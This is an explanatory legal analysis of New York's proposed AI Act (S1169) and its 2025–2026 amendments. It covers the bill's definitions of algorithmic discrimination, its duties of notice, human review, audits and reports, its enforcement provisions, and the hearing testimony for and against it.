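# The New York AI Act (S1169): Kristen Gonzalez's bill against algorithmic discrimination, 2025–2026

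## What the bill counts as discrimination by AI, and whom it covers

The New York AI Act is a bill in the New York State Legislature that would hold companies responsible when AI systems contribute to discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and schooling. Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, represents the 59th Senate district and chairs the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. She introduced it on January 8, 2025, as Senate Bill 1169 (S1169), and it has not become law.

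The New York Senate and Assembly must both pass the same text before the governor can sign it, so a senator looks for an Assembly member to carry an identical companion bill. Michaelle Solages carries this one, as A8884. When a sponsor amends a bill, the Senate reprints it with a new letter, so the New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025) began as 1169 and later became 1169-A and 1169-B. A bill remains active for a two-year term. If only one house passes it in the first year, it returns to that house the next January and starts again, as this one did according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*.

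The New York State Senate passed the amended *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), print 1169-A, in June 2025. That version would have let injured people sue. In June 2026, the Senate passed print 1169-B, which the attorney general would enforce.

Between the two, on January 15, 2026, Gonzalez's committee held a public hearing with twenty witnesses in six panels: unions, technology and employer associations, organizations that use AI, academics and auditors, national advocacy groups, and community groups. They were all discussing the 2025 text. The hearing notice, the New York State Senate's *Public Hearing* (2026), limited the subject to the private sector. The fullest account is Gonzalez's *Hearing Report* (2026), released on May 13, sixteen days before the last amendment. In places it reads as if written by the bill's sponsor, which it was, but it sets out the objections in detail.

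### Algorithmic discrimination

Suppose an employer in Buffalo buys a program to rank résumés. The program was trained on the résumés of people other employers hired, and nobody gave it any information about sex or race. It scores four hundred applicants for a supervisor's job, and a recruiter reads the top thirty.

In the 2026 text, algorithmic discrimination occurs whenever relying on an AI system "contributes to unjustified differential treatment or impacts" that disfavor people because of a protected trait. The traits include age, race, religion, sex, disability, immigration status, having been a victim of domestic violence, and any other classification protected by state or federal law. The 2025 text also named pregnancy, height, weight and reproductive health care. The 2026 catch-all probably covers pregnancy, which federal employment law protects, but it seems less likely to cover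 height and weight.

The word "impacts" matters because a differential impact can come from a rule that never mentions the trait, whereas differential treatment means handling people differently because of the trait itself. Rahnold Thomas, of the NAACP's New York State Conference, gave the hearing an example from his work on a job program for low-income communities. The data showed that some applicants had been late to work, so the algorithm began to favor people who lived near the office. That shut out residents of Queens and the Bronx, whose communities made up 90 percent of the people the program was meant to serve.

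Thomas correctly argued that outcomes like this are legal under rules that prohibit only differential treatment. Senator Julia Salazar pointed out at the same hearing that fair housing law already allows a finding of discrimination based on impact alone, without proof of intent. The bill would extend that approach to every field it lists.

"Contributes" sets a low bar for causation, since the ranking need not be the main reason the Buffalo employer passed over a woman. "Unjustified" narrows what counts as discrimination, but the bill does not define the word. An employer that requires a forklift license will probably reject more women than men, which is presumably allowed if the job involves driving a forklift. The courts would have to decide how strong the business reason must be.

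The definition has three exclusions:

- **Testing.** A developer or deployer may test its own system to find and prevent bias. Without this exclusion, an employer that fed the program pairs of invented résumés, identical except for the name, might be breaking the law in order to obey it.
- **Widening the pool.** A company may expand its pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. On its wording this covers recruiting at more colleges. It does not obviously cover adding points to some applicants' scores.
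- **Private clubs.** Clubs that are not in fact open to the public fall outside, an exception taken from the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964.

A harmful mistake counts as discrimination under the bill only if it is linked to a protected trait. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, told the hearing about a hospital patient in serious pain who lost her opioid prescription after a database called NarxCare flagged her as a likely addict. It had mixed up her records with those of her dog, whose medicines were listed under her name. That error was not based on a protected trait, but the bill's rules on notice and appeal would still help such a patient because they apply to certain kinds of decisions, whether or not bias is involved.

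The prohibition is separate from the definition. Section 106 of the 2026 text makes it unlawful for a developer or deployer to fail to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination from a high-risk AI system. The original version was much stricter because it outlawed using or selling a high-risk system that produced algorithmic discrimination, no matter how careful the company had been.

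### Consequential decisions and high-risk systems

A consequential decision is one with a "material, legal or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to certain goods, or on the cost, terms or availability of those goods. The 2026 text lists employment (hiring, firing, pay, promotion and the management of workers), education, housing, family planning and child protective assessments, health care and health insurance, financial services, and legal services.

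Route Fifty's *New York lawmakers are ready to try regulating the AI industry again* (2026) noted before the hearing that the state's earlier attempts to rein in the industry had been watered down. This bill's list of covered areas has also shrunk. The original version included grading and cheating detection, automated task allocation at work, utilities such as water and internet access, and government services, all of which were removed in June 2025. Law enforcement and radiology were removed in 2026.

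The bill covers a system that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. In both the 2025 and 2026 texts, a factor is substantial if it is material in making the decision or is capable of altering the outcome. In the original print, it was enough that the factor "assists". The Buffalo ranking qualifies easily, since the recruiter never reads the résumé of an applicant ranked 31st. Human review would not exempt the tool. Even if the recruiter read all four hundred résumés with the scores printed in the margin, the ranking would still qualify, because seeing a score could change her decision.

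The bill treats every system that is a substantial factor in such decisions as high-risk. A system is also high-risk if, once deployed, it will have a material impact on someone's legal rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare, even when no consequential decision is involved. For example, a supermarket might use cameras to match shoppers' faces against a list of suspected thieves. Buying groceries is not on the list of consequential decisions, but the cameras plausibly affect civil liberties.

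All three prints contain that test in the same words, but it has little effect in the 2026 text because of whom the bill binds.

### Developers and deployers

The 2026 text defines a developer as a person or company that trains an AI system, initiates its training, or substantially changes one. A deployer is a person or company that uses an AI system or makes it available to others. People who use AI for personal purposes are not deployers, an exception that was not in the original print. In the Buffalo case, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer.

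If the employer retrains the program on its own past hires, it becomes a developer as well as a deployer. Chris Gilrein of TechNet, an association of technology companies, complained at the hearing that the 2025 text left it unclear when liability passes from developer to deployer after a substantial change. The 2026 text defines such a change more narrowly, as one that is intentional and has significant and material effects on what the system does or is for. It still has no rule for when liability passes, so the employer takes on a developer's duties and nothing relieves the software company of its own.

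The 2026 text also defines a narrower class of "covered" deployers and developers. A covered deployer uses a high-risk system to make consequential decisions about people, and a covered developer trained a system used for such decisions. Most of the duties, including notice, human review, audits and reports, apply only to this class, but the duty of reasonable care applies to every developer and deployer. So the supermarket would have to take reasonable care that its cameras do not misidentify Black shoppers more often than white ones, but it would not have to commission an audit just because it uses the cameras.

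Section 107 applies the bill to companies that do business in New York or aim products or services at its residents. The definitions set no minimum size, so a dentist with four employees who buys the résumé program is a covered deployer.

### Four harder cases

The 2026 text excludes spreadsheets by name from what counts as AI, along with calculators, databases and spam filters, but only if the software does not materially affect anyone's rights, benefits, safety or welfare. A spreadsheet that a recruiter uses to keep applicants' names is therefore excluded. One that adds up points for years of experience probably doesn't count as AI either, but for a different reason. The definition of an AI system requires a model derived by automated analysis, and a formula typed in by hand is not one. If an analyst fits a statistical model to ten years of hiring data inside the spreadsheet and scores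 applicants with it, the spreadsheet does the same job as a bought program, and the exclusion would not apply.

A hospital uses AI to help read mammograms. The bill counts health care decisions as consequential "except for radiology", so this system does not make the hospital a covered deployer. But the exception appears only in the definition of a consequential decision. A program that can help find a tumor or miss one surely has a material impact on safety, so it is still high-risk, and the hospital and the developer still owe reasonable care. The hearing included evidence for and against this exception. Erin Dupree of the Greater New York Hospital Association praised AI for improving cancer detection in mammography, while Gonzalez cited a 2022 study in which radiology models could infer a patient's race from scans and performed worse for patients with darker skin. The wording also leaves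 unclear whether an insurer's refusal to pay for a scan counts as radiology.

The bill's 2026 text exempts the state government, local governments, school districts and the public universities. The 2025 text had no such exemption and covered law enforcement, although a police department fits awkwardly into its definition of a deployer, which was based largely on commerce. Gonzalez has a separate law for the public sector, the LOADinG Act of 2024. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *New York AI Act Memo of Support* (2025) presented the AI Act as doing for private companies what LOADinG does for government.

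Odetty Tineo of DC 37, a union of New York City workers, gave one of the more troubling examples at the hearing. She described an audit of a tool that the city's child welfare agency uses to pick families for investigation. The tool relied on data more than a decade old and on factors that stood in for race. Because of the exemption, the bill no longer covers city agencies, even though child protective assessments are still on its list of consequential decisions. It would still cover a private company that trained such a tool and sold it to the city.

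A landlord who pastes six rental applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks which tenant to choose is a covered deployer. The personal-use exception does not apply to him because letting apartments is a business. Salazar put a similar case to Ondrej Linda of the property site Zillow, who agreed that the landlord is responsible because he chose to use the tool and act on its output.

The chatbot company is a harder case. Read literally, the bill covers it as a developer because somebody has used a system it trained to make a consequential decision, even if the company never imagined that use. Section 108(6) of the 2026 text is for developers that don't want their systems used for high-risk purposes. Such a developer must sign a written contract with every deployer it authorizes that rules out those uses. It must also have reasonable technical safeguards to prevent or detect them,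 or show that it took other reasonable steps. It must state prominently on its website, in its marketing and in its licenses that nobody may use the system this way, and it must keep the contracts for at least five years. Developers with contracts already in force get eighteen months to amend them.

Under the "Developer safe harbor" section of the 2025 text, a developer who took these steps "may be exempt" from most of its duties. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the hearing that this undercut the complaint about compliance costs, since a developer could opt out. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, worried about abuse and asked for a clarification that the safe harbor does not apply when a developer knows, or should know, that a customer is using its model for consequential decisions.

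The Senate did not add her clarification, but it removed the word "exempt". The steps are now duties, and the text states no reward for taking them. If everyone keeps to the contract, nobody uses the system for consequential decisions, and whether the company is covered doesn't come up. If the landlord breaks the contract, the company can point to its precautions as evidence of reasonable care, but it still seems to fit the definition of a covered developer. The contract is also a practical problem, because "fully executed" suggests that both the company and each deployer sign it, and a chatbot company with many small business customers may have only their clicks on its terms of service.

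### The dispute over breadth

Business groups argued that these definitions would catch ordinary software. The Business Council of New York State warned in its opposition memo, *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* (2026), that they would cover everyday systems that companies do not use to make consequential decisions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), in its letter *Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2026), objected to "broad definitions" and to holding developers liable when third parties drive the outcome. SHRM, the association of human resources managers, asked for a narrower definition of "high-risk". Its witness, Alex Alonso, said that ambiguous terms in New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools had led employers to over-comply or to put off using the tools. The Business Software Alliance, by contrast, agreed that AI in employment, housing and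 health care needs legal guardrails, and Gonzalez records no complaint from it about the breadth of "high-risk".

The Business Council's objection, as worded, is mostly wrong. Software that a company uses only internally, and that is not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, is not an AI system under either text. A program that orders office supplies or drafts marketing copy is excluded unless it affects somebody's rights or welfare in some other way.

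Alex Pena (2026), in *Partnership Testimony on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Consequential Decisions*, made a better case on behalf of the Partnership for New York City, a group of large employers and investors. He objected to the phrase "capable of altering", saying that a company that uses AI to sort customer-service tickets or flag fraud may not know in advance whether the tool is high-risk. Under the bill's list, a shoe shop that sorts complaints with AI is not making a consequential decision, but a health insurer that sorts appeals against refused claims may well be. A fraud flag that freezes a bank account affects access to financial services, while one that blocks the return of a sweater does not. In most of these cases the deployer can tell whether the tool is high-risk, because it knows what it is using the tool for. That is harder for a developer who sells the same software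 to the shoe shop and the insurer, and the exclusions do not resolve Pena and CCIA's valid objection on this point.

Supporters answered that the harms come from many kinds of software and arise at more than one stage of a decision. Senator John Liu observed that AI already cuts down large pools of applicants before any person looks at them, so a definition limited to final decisions would miss the stage where most people lose their chance. Mia McDonald of the Communications Workers of America described software that scores the tone of call-center workers and GPS systems that can flag a technician's bathroom stop and lead to discipline, though neither tool hires or fires anyone by itself. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America argued that chatbots and older scoring systems raise the same questions, since both take in data, process it and produce an output. Hall even called the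 scope narrow, because it is limited to serious decisions and material effects on rights or safety.

The bill's broad scope could discourage employers from using tools that reduce bias. Pena argued that human judgment is often biased in ways nobody records, and that a well-designed tool can make decisions fairer and leave a trail for reviewers to check. Recruiters who use a ranking program take on the bill's duties, while those who rely on intuition are subject only to existing law. An employer who is unsure where the bill's coverage ends can avoid those duties by going back to intuition. How much that matters depends on whether the tools in use are fairer than the people they assist, and the hearing produced examples of biased tools but no general comparison.

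Gonzalez asked Pena whether his members would accept a narrower scope. He did not propose one and named private lawsuits as the central concern, which suggests that the definitions alarmed business largely because of how plaintiffs' lawyers might use them. When the Senate amended the bill in May 2026, it removed the provision for private lawsuits but left "capable of altering" unchanged.

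## What companies would have to do: notice, human review, audits and reports

Suppose a woman applies for a supervisor's job in Buffalo and the employer uses an AI program to rank applicants. Section 108 of the Senate's 2026 text requires the employer to tell her, at the "immediate onset" of their dealings, that AI will make the decision or help to make it. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and available in every language in which the employer offers its services. A notice at the top of the online application form would probably be enough.

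The New York State Senate's 2025 text required more. An employer had to give an applicant notice five business days before using the program, unless she waived the delay, and she could opt out and have a person decide instead. Gonzalez's hearing report records several objections. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, an association of technology companies, predicted "notice fatigue". SHRM's Alex Alonso said advance notice and opt-outs would disrupt hiring and deprive job seekers of opportunities. The hospital association said a five-day wait was impractical because its members already used AI so widely in clinical work.

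The Senate dropped both the wait and the opt-out. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, had asked it to keep the opt-out, which she considered cheap for companies and valuable to the people they judge. All that remains is a clause preserving a person's "option to request human review", in an exception that waives the notice when a delay would hurt someone who urgently needs a benefit, such as emergency funds.

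The employer must send the applicant a second notice within ten days (five in the 2025 text), telling her that it used a high-risk system and how to appeal. The notice need not include her score, what the program considered or why she was rejected. She may contest the decision, send supporting information and obtain a human review, but without those details she would have to guess what to rebut. Maren Hurley-Matz of the New Economy Project, which runs a legal hotline for low-income New Yorkers, wanted the notices to explain the risks of AI and people's legal rights, but the Senate did not add that requirement.

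If the applicant expressly consents, a lawyer or union representative can receive the notices and appeal for her. Mia McDonald of the Communications Workers of America had gone further, asking that employers notify unions whenever they bring in a new AI tool.

The employer has 45 days to answer an appeal and may extend that once by another 45. If it sends the second notice on day 10 and the applicant appeals immediately, the answer is due by day 55, or by day 100 with the extension. By then someone else probably has the job, and the bill does not require the employer to keep it open. Hurley-Matz asked for a shorter period because people in financial trouble cannot wait that long, but the Senate did not change it. The appeal is more useful to a bank customer disputing a credit limit, which the bank can still change three months later.

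### Human review of every decision

The Senate removed the opt-out and added a broader duty. Section 108(4) of the 2026 text requires a company to have people meaningfully review "each consequential decision" it makes using a high-risk system, whether or not anyone appeals. The reviewers must understand the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use, and have authority to change the decision.

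The recruiter in Buffalo reads thirty of four hundred résumés. Rejecting the other 370 applicants affects their access to a job, so those rejections are consequential decisions too. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take her about twelve hours. At the same pace, a retail chain with ten thousand applicants would need about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person, which would cancel much of the saving the chain bought the program for.

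Section 108(4) attaches the review to each decision, and a court would probably give weight to the word "each". A less demanding reading is possible because the definition refers to review, oversight and control "of the AI system", which might mean that a trained person checks how the ranking works, samples the results and can overrule it. New York already has a roughly similar rule for state government, which the teachers' union NYSUT (2025) described as "continued operational human review".

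Even on the strict reading, the review could be cursory. The bill sets no minimum time and requires no record of what the reviewer looked at, so a recruiter could confirm ten thousand rankings at five seconds each in about fourteen hours. Dupree had proposed a better rule for health insurers: a qualified clinician would make every denial and document whether they had read the patient's record and for how long. The bill also lets a recruiter hear the appeal against her own decision.

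The amendment gave labor what it wanted on human review. Odetty Tineo of DC 37 had called for mandatory human oversight of all automated decisions that affect workers. Businesses were left worse off. Spyropoulos had argued that human review of every appeal would cost small firms too much, and Pena had warned that notices, opt-outs and appeals would slow high-volume operations. Sorelle Friedler, who supports the bill, described a sensible approach in which simple decisions go through quickly and difficult ones get more human attention, but a duty to review every decision leaves little room for it.

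### Audits and what they would cost

Section 110 requires both the software company and the employer to commission audits. Each audit must determine whether the audited company took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, and must evaluate its risk management program. The employer's audit must also test whether the system is accurate and reliable as the employer actually uses it.

The auditor must be independent. A company may not hire an auditor it has commissioned for any other service in the past twelve months, including financial audits and consulting, or one that plans to develop or deploy a competing AI system within five years. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors may use AI for part of the work, such as finding patterns in a system's behavior, but not for all of it.

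The only prices in the hearing report came from Danny Manimbo of Schellman, an auditing firm. His prices were for audits under ISO 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organizations manage AI. He put the first year at $20,000 to $50,000 and later years toward the lower end of that range. The table applies those prices to one new system over six years, assuming each company waits until the last permitted month.

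| | Employer | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Months in which audits fall due | 6, 18, 42, 66 | 6, 18, 30, 42, 54, 66 |
| Number of audits | 4 | 6 |
| Total at $20,000 each | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Total at $50,000 each | $200,000 | $300,000 |

The bottom row shows the maximum cost at Manimbo's prices. If the first audit cost $50,000 and each later one $20,000, the employer would pay $110,000 and the software company $150,000. But Manimbo described yearly reviews, so an employer that maintained an ISO certificate might pay for six rounds instead of four. Staff time would be an additional cost.

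Gonzalez called these prices a reasonable cost of due diligence for systems that materially affect people's lives. The Business Council of New York State replied that they were unreasonable for small and medium-sized businesses. Both can be right, since a bank could easily afford $110,000 over six years, while a manufacturer that hires one supervisor a year might do better to stop using the program.

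The 2026 text lets a company use one of its own employees as the auditor if an outside audit would cost more than one percent of the company's fair market value. If an audit costs $20,000, this exception covers firms worth less than $2 million. If it costs $50,000, the exception covers firms worth less than $5 million. A manufacturer worth $10 million would not qualify in either case, so the exception would not help many of the midsize employers on whose behalf SHRM objected. A dentist with four employees probably would qualify, but one of those employees would need to be able to judge whether a hiring program is accurate.

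Most of the act would take effect a year after becoming law, and the audit section would take effect a year after that. Companies would have eighteen months from the act's effective date to file a first report and audit for systems already in use on that date.

### The dispute over audits

Industry witnesses argued that nobody knows how to do these audits properly. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance pointed out that no professional body certifies AI auditors and that standards are still developing. She also worried about giving auditors access to trade secrets and consumer data. The alliance had already called the audit regime "extensive and unworkable" in *BSA Voices Strong Concerns on New York AI Act*. Pensyl preferred to have companies assess their own systems and run risk management programs, both of which the bill also requires.

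Gonzalez's fourth panel answered them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that companies that don't know how to audit their AI should not release it, and that not knowing how had not stopped them from investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Stoyanovich compared audits to drug trials, in which researchers can find out whether a treatment works without knowing exactly how. Friedler said that the Biden and Trump administrations had both required independent review, human oversight and appeals for AI that the federal government uses or buys. That is good evidence that large suppliers can meet such rules, but weak evidence about firms that have never sold to the federal government.

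Pena asked what it means to pass an audit. The 2025 text partly answered this by barring a company from using or selling a high-risk system without an independent audit "confirming" that the company had taken reasonable care. The Business Council feared that this sort of mandate would let private auditors decide which products could launch. The 2026 text has no such condition. An employer with a bad audit must file it with the state, but section 110 does not require the employer to stop using the program. Auditors therefore could not block a system, and companies would have much less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

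The lack of a standard also troubled supporters of the bill. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project argued that the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was never meant for audits. She said nobody could use it to decide whether an algorithm passes or fails. She wanted the attorney general or a legislative commission to write a New York standard. The 2026 text allows but does not require the attorney general to make rules about what audits assess.

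The Senate accepted ISO 42001, so a "satisfactory" ISO audit, done on schedule, now meets the audit duty. This largely answers the complaint that no standard exists, because accredited firms already certify companies under ISO 42001. It could also reduce the cost for companies with several tools, because a single certification could cover a company's high-risk uses, according to Manimbo.

But the ISO standard, as Manimbo himself explained, governs how an organization manages AI, not what the AI produces. He argued that most failures come from organizational weaknesses, such as unclear responsibility and poor monitoring, rather than flawed algorithms. He may be right, although his firm sells these audits. In Rahnold Thomas's job program, an ISO auditor would check whether the organization had a process for noticing that the algorithm favored people who lived near the office. Under the bill's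 own audit, someone would have to evaluate how accurate the system was in use and whether the organization had taken reasonable care. A company that chooses the ISO route can skip that evaluation, which seems a large concession.

Auditors are still in short supply. Chowdhury, despite her impatience with the industry's argument, described her own field as small, underfunded and already overloaded. The Business Council complained in April 2026 that the twelve-month bar would reduce the number of available auditors, but the Senate kept it. The bar may also prevent a software company from using the same auditor two years in a row, because its audits are due every year. That would be a problem for ISO certification, in which the same firm would normally carry out the later reviews, and the bill does not clearly exempt ISO audits.

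Spyropoulos feared that companies would choose auditors who give favorable results. The twelve-month bar guards against that, since an auditor who cannot count on next year's contract has less reason to please the client. Loosening the bar would enlarge the pool of auditors but make the audits less trustworthy.

### Reports, risk programs and the supposed safe harbor

Section 111 requires both companies to send reports, with their latest audit, to the state's Department of Financial Services. The employer must describe how it uses the program, including any use the software company has ruled out. It must also assess the risk of discrimination, the steps it has taken to address that risk, and the costs and benefits for the people affected. The software company must describe the program's intended uses, how it developed the program, and the training data. Reports follow the same timetable as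 audits, with an extra one due within six months of any substantial change. Spyropoulos called this a "compliance treadmill". The 2026 text defines a substantial change more narrowly, which should reduce the number of extra reports.

A financial regulator is an unusual choice to receive reports on résumé software. The RAISE Act, New York's law on developers of the most advanced AI models, probably explains the choice. Amendments signed in March 2026 gave the same department broad authority to make rules under that law and enforce it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department also has some relevant experience. Hurley-Matz told the hearing that in 2024 the department required insurers to show that they were not using stand-ins for protected traits in underwriting or pricing.

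The 2025 text would have required companies to send their reports to the attorney general, who would have had to publish them and the audits, with redactions, in an online database. Pena objected that this would expose sensitive operational details and do little for consumers. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which backed the reporting rules in EPIC (2026), saw the database as a way for people to learn about systems used to make decisions about them. The Senate removed the database from the bill.

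That change also hurts employers. The software company's report must include whatever an employer needs to understand the program's output and meet its own duties. But the company files the report with the state, and the 2026 text doesn't require it to give the employer a copy. With a public database, the employer could have looked up the report. Now it would have to negotiate for the information in its contract, which is easier for a large bank than for a dentist's office. At the hearing, Assembly sponsor Michaelle Solages asked Alonso what vendors must give employers so that they can comply, and he talked about education and support.

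Section 112 requires a written risk management program that names the people and processes a company uses to find and reduce discrimination. The company must keep the program up to date, and one program may cover several systems. The program must be reasonable given the company's size, the system's uses, the data involved, and the guidance in NIST's framework or ISO 42001, which the Senate added to the bill in 2026. Pensyl and Chris Gilrein of TechNet both endorsed the NIST framework at the hearing, so industry disputes this part of the bill least.

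Under section 112, a developer that complies with section 1422 of the General Business Law satisfies the program requirement. Section 1422 appears to belong to the RAISE Act, since a separate bill from the New York State Senate (2026) on developers of frontier models amends section 1420 of the same law. A large AI company could therefore meet a duty to manage discrimination by following rules written for a different purpose, the safety and transparency of its most powerful models.

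Under the amended bill, a company whose risk program follows NIST's framework or ISO 42001 probably meets the program duty. A satisfactory ISO audit also meets the audit duty, but following NIST's framework doesn't count as an audit. An employer that follows either framework must still give notice, review decisions, hear appeals and file reports, and it isn't immune from claims if its program discriminates. O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the bill as creating a "safe harbor" for companies whose risk programs follow either framework.

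### Social scoring and whistleblowers

Section 113 bans social scoring, in the same words as the 2025 text. It covers AI systems that rate people's trustworthiness over time from their social behavior or personality. The ban applies if the score leads to unfair or disproportionate treatment, to treatment in a setting unrelated to the original data, or to a violation of rights. For example, a landlord could not reject tenants because a program had rated them unreliable based on years of their social media posts. The ban applies to every company and person the bill covers, not just those making consequential decisions.

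Under Section 109, a company could not stop an employee from taking evidence of a violation to the attorney general, or punish the employee for doing so. An employee harmed by a violation could ask a court for relief. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told the hearing that the public usually learns about harmful systems from whistleblowers and journalists. He cited ProPublica's reporting on an algorithm that the insurer Cigna used to reject claims in bulk.

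Companies must also tell employees who work on these systems about their rights, and set up an internal channel for anonymous complaints, with monthly updates to whoever complained. In a dental office with four employees, it would be easy to work out who that was. Section 109 protects disclosures to the attorney general but not to reporters, so its protection is narrower than Winters's example might suggest.

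## Who could sue, and who would have to prove what

A breach of the duty of reasonable care in section 106 of the 2026 text is an "unlawful discriminatory practice". The 2025 text imposed the same duty in section 86. Neither text defines reasonable care, which in other areas of law usually means what a sensible company would do in the circumstances. The Buffalo employer would probably need to check its résumé program for bias before relying on it and monitor the results afterward. If it did both and the program still favored men in a way nobody could have foreseen, the employer would not have breached section 106.

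Section 108(3) looks stricter. It makes the covered deployer or developer "legally responsible for quality and accuracy of all consequential decisions made", including any algorithmic discrimination, and does not mention care. A court could read it as making companies liable even when they were careful, which would make section 106 largely redundant. It could also read the clause as only preventing an employer from blaming the software.

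The clause also does not make clear whether the employer or the software company pays. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project asked for explicit joint and several liability, which would let an injured person recover the whole loss from either company. She also wanted the bill to specify that an employer could not use the software company's inadequate audit as a defense. The Senate added neither provision.

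### Enforcement in the two texts

Section 89-c of the New York State Senate's 2025 text created a "private right of action by plenary proceeding" (an ordinary lawsuit) for "any person harmed by any violation" of certain sections. The list covered notice and appeals, whistleblowers, audits, reports, risk programs and social scoring, but not the duty of reasonable care in section 86. It also included the clause on legal responsibility, so an applicant could still have sued over discrimination, perhaps without having to prove carelessness.

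Under the bill, the court "shall award compensatory damages and legal fees to the prevailing party". Taken literally, this might have required an applicant who lost to pay the employer's legal fees. The drafters presumably meant winning plaintiffs, since a defendant has no damages to collect.

The New York State Senate deleted the private right of action from the 2026 text. Under section 114, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction after giving the company ten days' notice, and need not prove that anyone was injured. The court may also order restitution and impose a civil penalty.

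| | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue under the enforcement section | Attorney general and anyone harmed | Attorney general |
| Money for injured people | Damages and legal fees in private suits; restitution in the attorney general's | Restitution |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | $20,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation |
| Maximum penalty for a deployer | $20,000 per violation | $10,000 per violation |
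| Who benefits from the rebuttable presumption | Private plaintiffs | Attorney general |

Both texts set the penalty "for each violation" without explaining how to count violations. If the Buffalo employer forgets to give its four hundred applicants the first notice, it may have committed one violation, with a maximum penalty of $10,000, or four hundred, with a maximum of $4 million. A court could impose far less, but such a wide range makes it hard for a small company to judge its risk.

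Section 114 also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its list of sections the attorney general can enforce includes section 107, which nobody can violate because it only sets out where the bill applies. The list omits section 109 on whistleblowers, although the 2025 list included the equivalent section. It also omits section 106, the duty of reasonable care, probably deliberately, because the 2025 list also left it out and both versions enforce the duty through the Human Rights Law.

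### How the presumption works

A company facing a lawsuit can ask the court to throw it out before the two sides exchange evidence. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes this motion to dismiss as a legal "So what?" The defendant argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if everything in the complaint is true, so the judge accepts the plaintiff's facts at this stage. But the complaint must contain enough facts to support a claim, and someone rejected by a program she has never seen may have very few.

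Under the bill's rebuttable presumption, a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must presume that the AI system "was created and/or operated in violation of a specified law" and that the violation caused the alleged harm. The defendant can rebut this only with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. An audit counts as evidence, but the fact that one was done is not enough to rebut the presumption.

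Suppose the program in Buffalo ranked a woman 212th and she sued under the 2025 text, alleging that the program lowers women's scores and kept her from getting the job. The employer moves to dismiss, pointing out that she knows nothing about how the program works. The judge must still presume that the law was broken and that she didn't get the job as a result. A favorable audit would not be enough to rebut this. Records showing that the employer had filled the post before the program ranked anyone might well be clear and convincing evidence that the program did her no harm.

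The judge would then set the presumption aside and decide the motion under the ordinary rules. Without those records, the case would continue to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents. The presumption would not help the plaintiff at trial, where she would have to prove her case.

The 2025 text already limited the presumption to motions to dismiss, so no company would have had to pay damages because of it. The Business Council of New York State's complaint in April 2026 that the bill would treat companies as "guilty until proven innocent" is therefore misleading even for that text. The phrase is closer to the bill's legislative findings, which place on companies the "burden of responsibility of proving that AI products do not cause harm". But findings only help courts interpret a law and don't change who must prove what at trial.

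Pena's stronger objection was that a defendant would have to meet the higher standard at the start, before either side could test the facts in discovery. He expected this to put companies under great pressure to settle. That seems right, because discovery is expensive and a small firm might pay to end even a weak claim.

The wording is also broader than it needs to be. If the defendant fails to rebut the presumption, "the action shall not be dismissed". Taken literally, a case would continue even if the plaintiff had sued too late, or if the supposed AI was only a handwritten spreadsheet formula. A court would probably avoid that result, but the text has no exception for such cases.

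The 2026 text gives the presumption to the attorney general, who needs it less than a rejected applicant does. Section 112 already lets the attorney general demand a company's risk management program without suing, which an applicant cannot do.

### Arguments over private lawsuits

Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the hearing that private lawsuits were essential to enforcement. Worthington supported both the lawsuits and the presumption, and Maren Hurley-Matz of the New Economy Project included the right to sue among the bill's baseline protections. According to Gonzalez's report, the community panel's theme was that the people AI harms most are the least able to discover the harm or get a remedy. The two union witnesses focused on notice, bargaining and human oversight, and the report records no view from them on private lawsuits.

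Another argument for these lawsuits is that the attorney general can investigate a large landlord's screening software but not every rental application it rejects. If only the attorney general can sue, someone with a good but small case has to rely on a busy public office to take it up.

Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC and Alex Alonso of SHRM predicted that employers would abandon AI tools rather than risk being sued. Spyropoulos compared the bill to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. The comparison is only partly fair because the Illinois law sets minimum damages, so claims from a large workforce add up quickly, whereas the New York bill offered compensation for actual harm. An applicant who received no notice but would have been rejected anyway could have collected little.

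The Business Council cited a Dairy Queen on Long Island whose owners faced a $6 million lawsuit under a state law on how often employers must pay their workers, even though they had paid their workers in full. They settled for $450,000, of which $305,000 went to lawyers and fees, and the former workers each received less than $200. The 2025 text posed a similar risk because it let people sue over notices and reports and awarded legal fees to the winner. The example is less relevant to claims of direct harm, such as that of a woman who lost a job because of a biased ranking.

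Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance wanted only the attorney general to be able to enforce the bill, so that companies would get consistent guidance instead of conflicting court rulings. This is a good reason to be cautious about private lawsuits while nobody knows exactly what "reasonable care" or "unjustified" means. But exclusive enforcement would provide that guidance only if the attorney general brought enough cases to settle those questions, and Senator John Liu asked at the hearing whether the office had the expertise to examine AI in every industry.

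Pena and Alonso objected to combining private lawsuits with the presumption. The Senate removed the lawsuits and kept the presumption. It could instead have met their objection by removing the presumption and letting people sue on ordinary terms.

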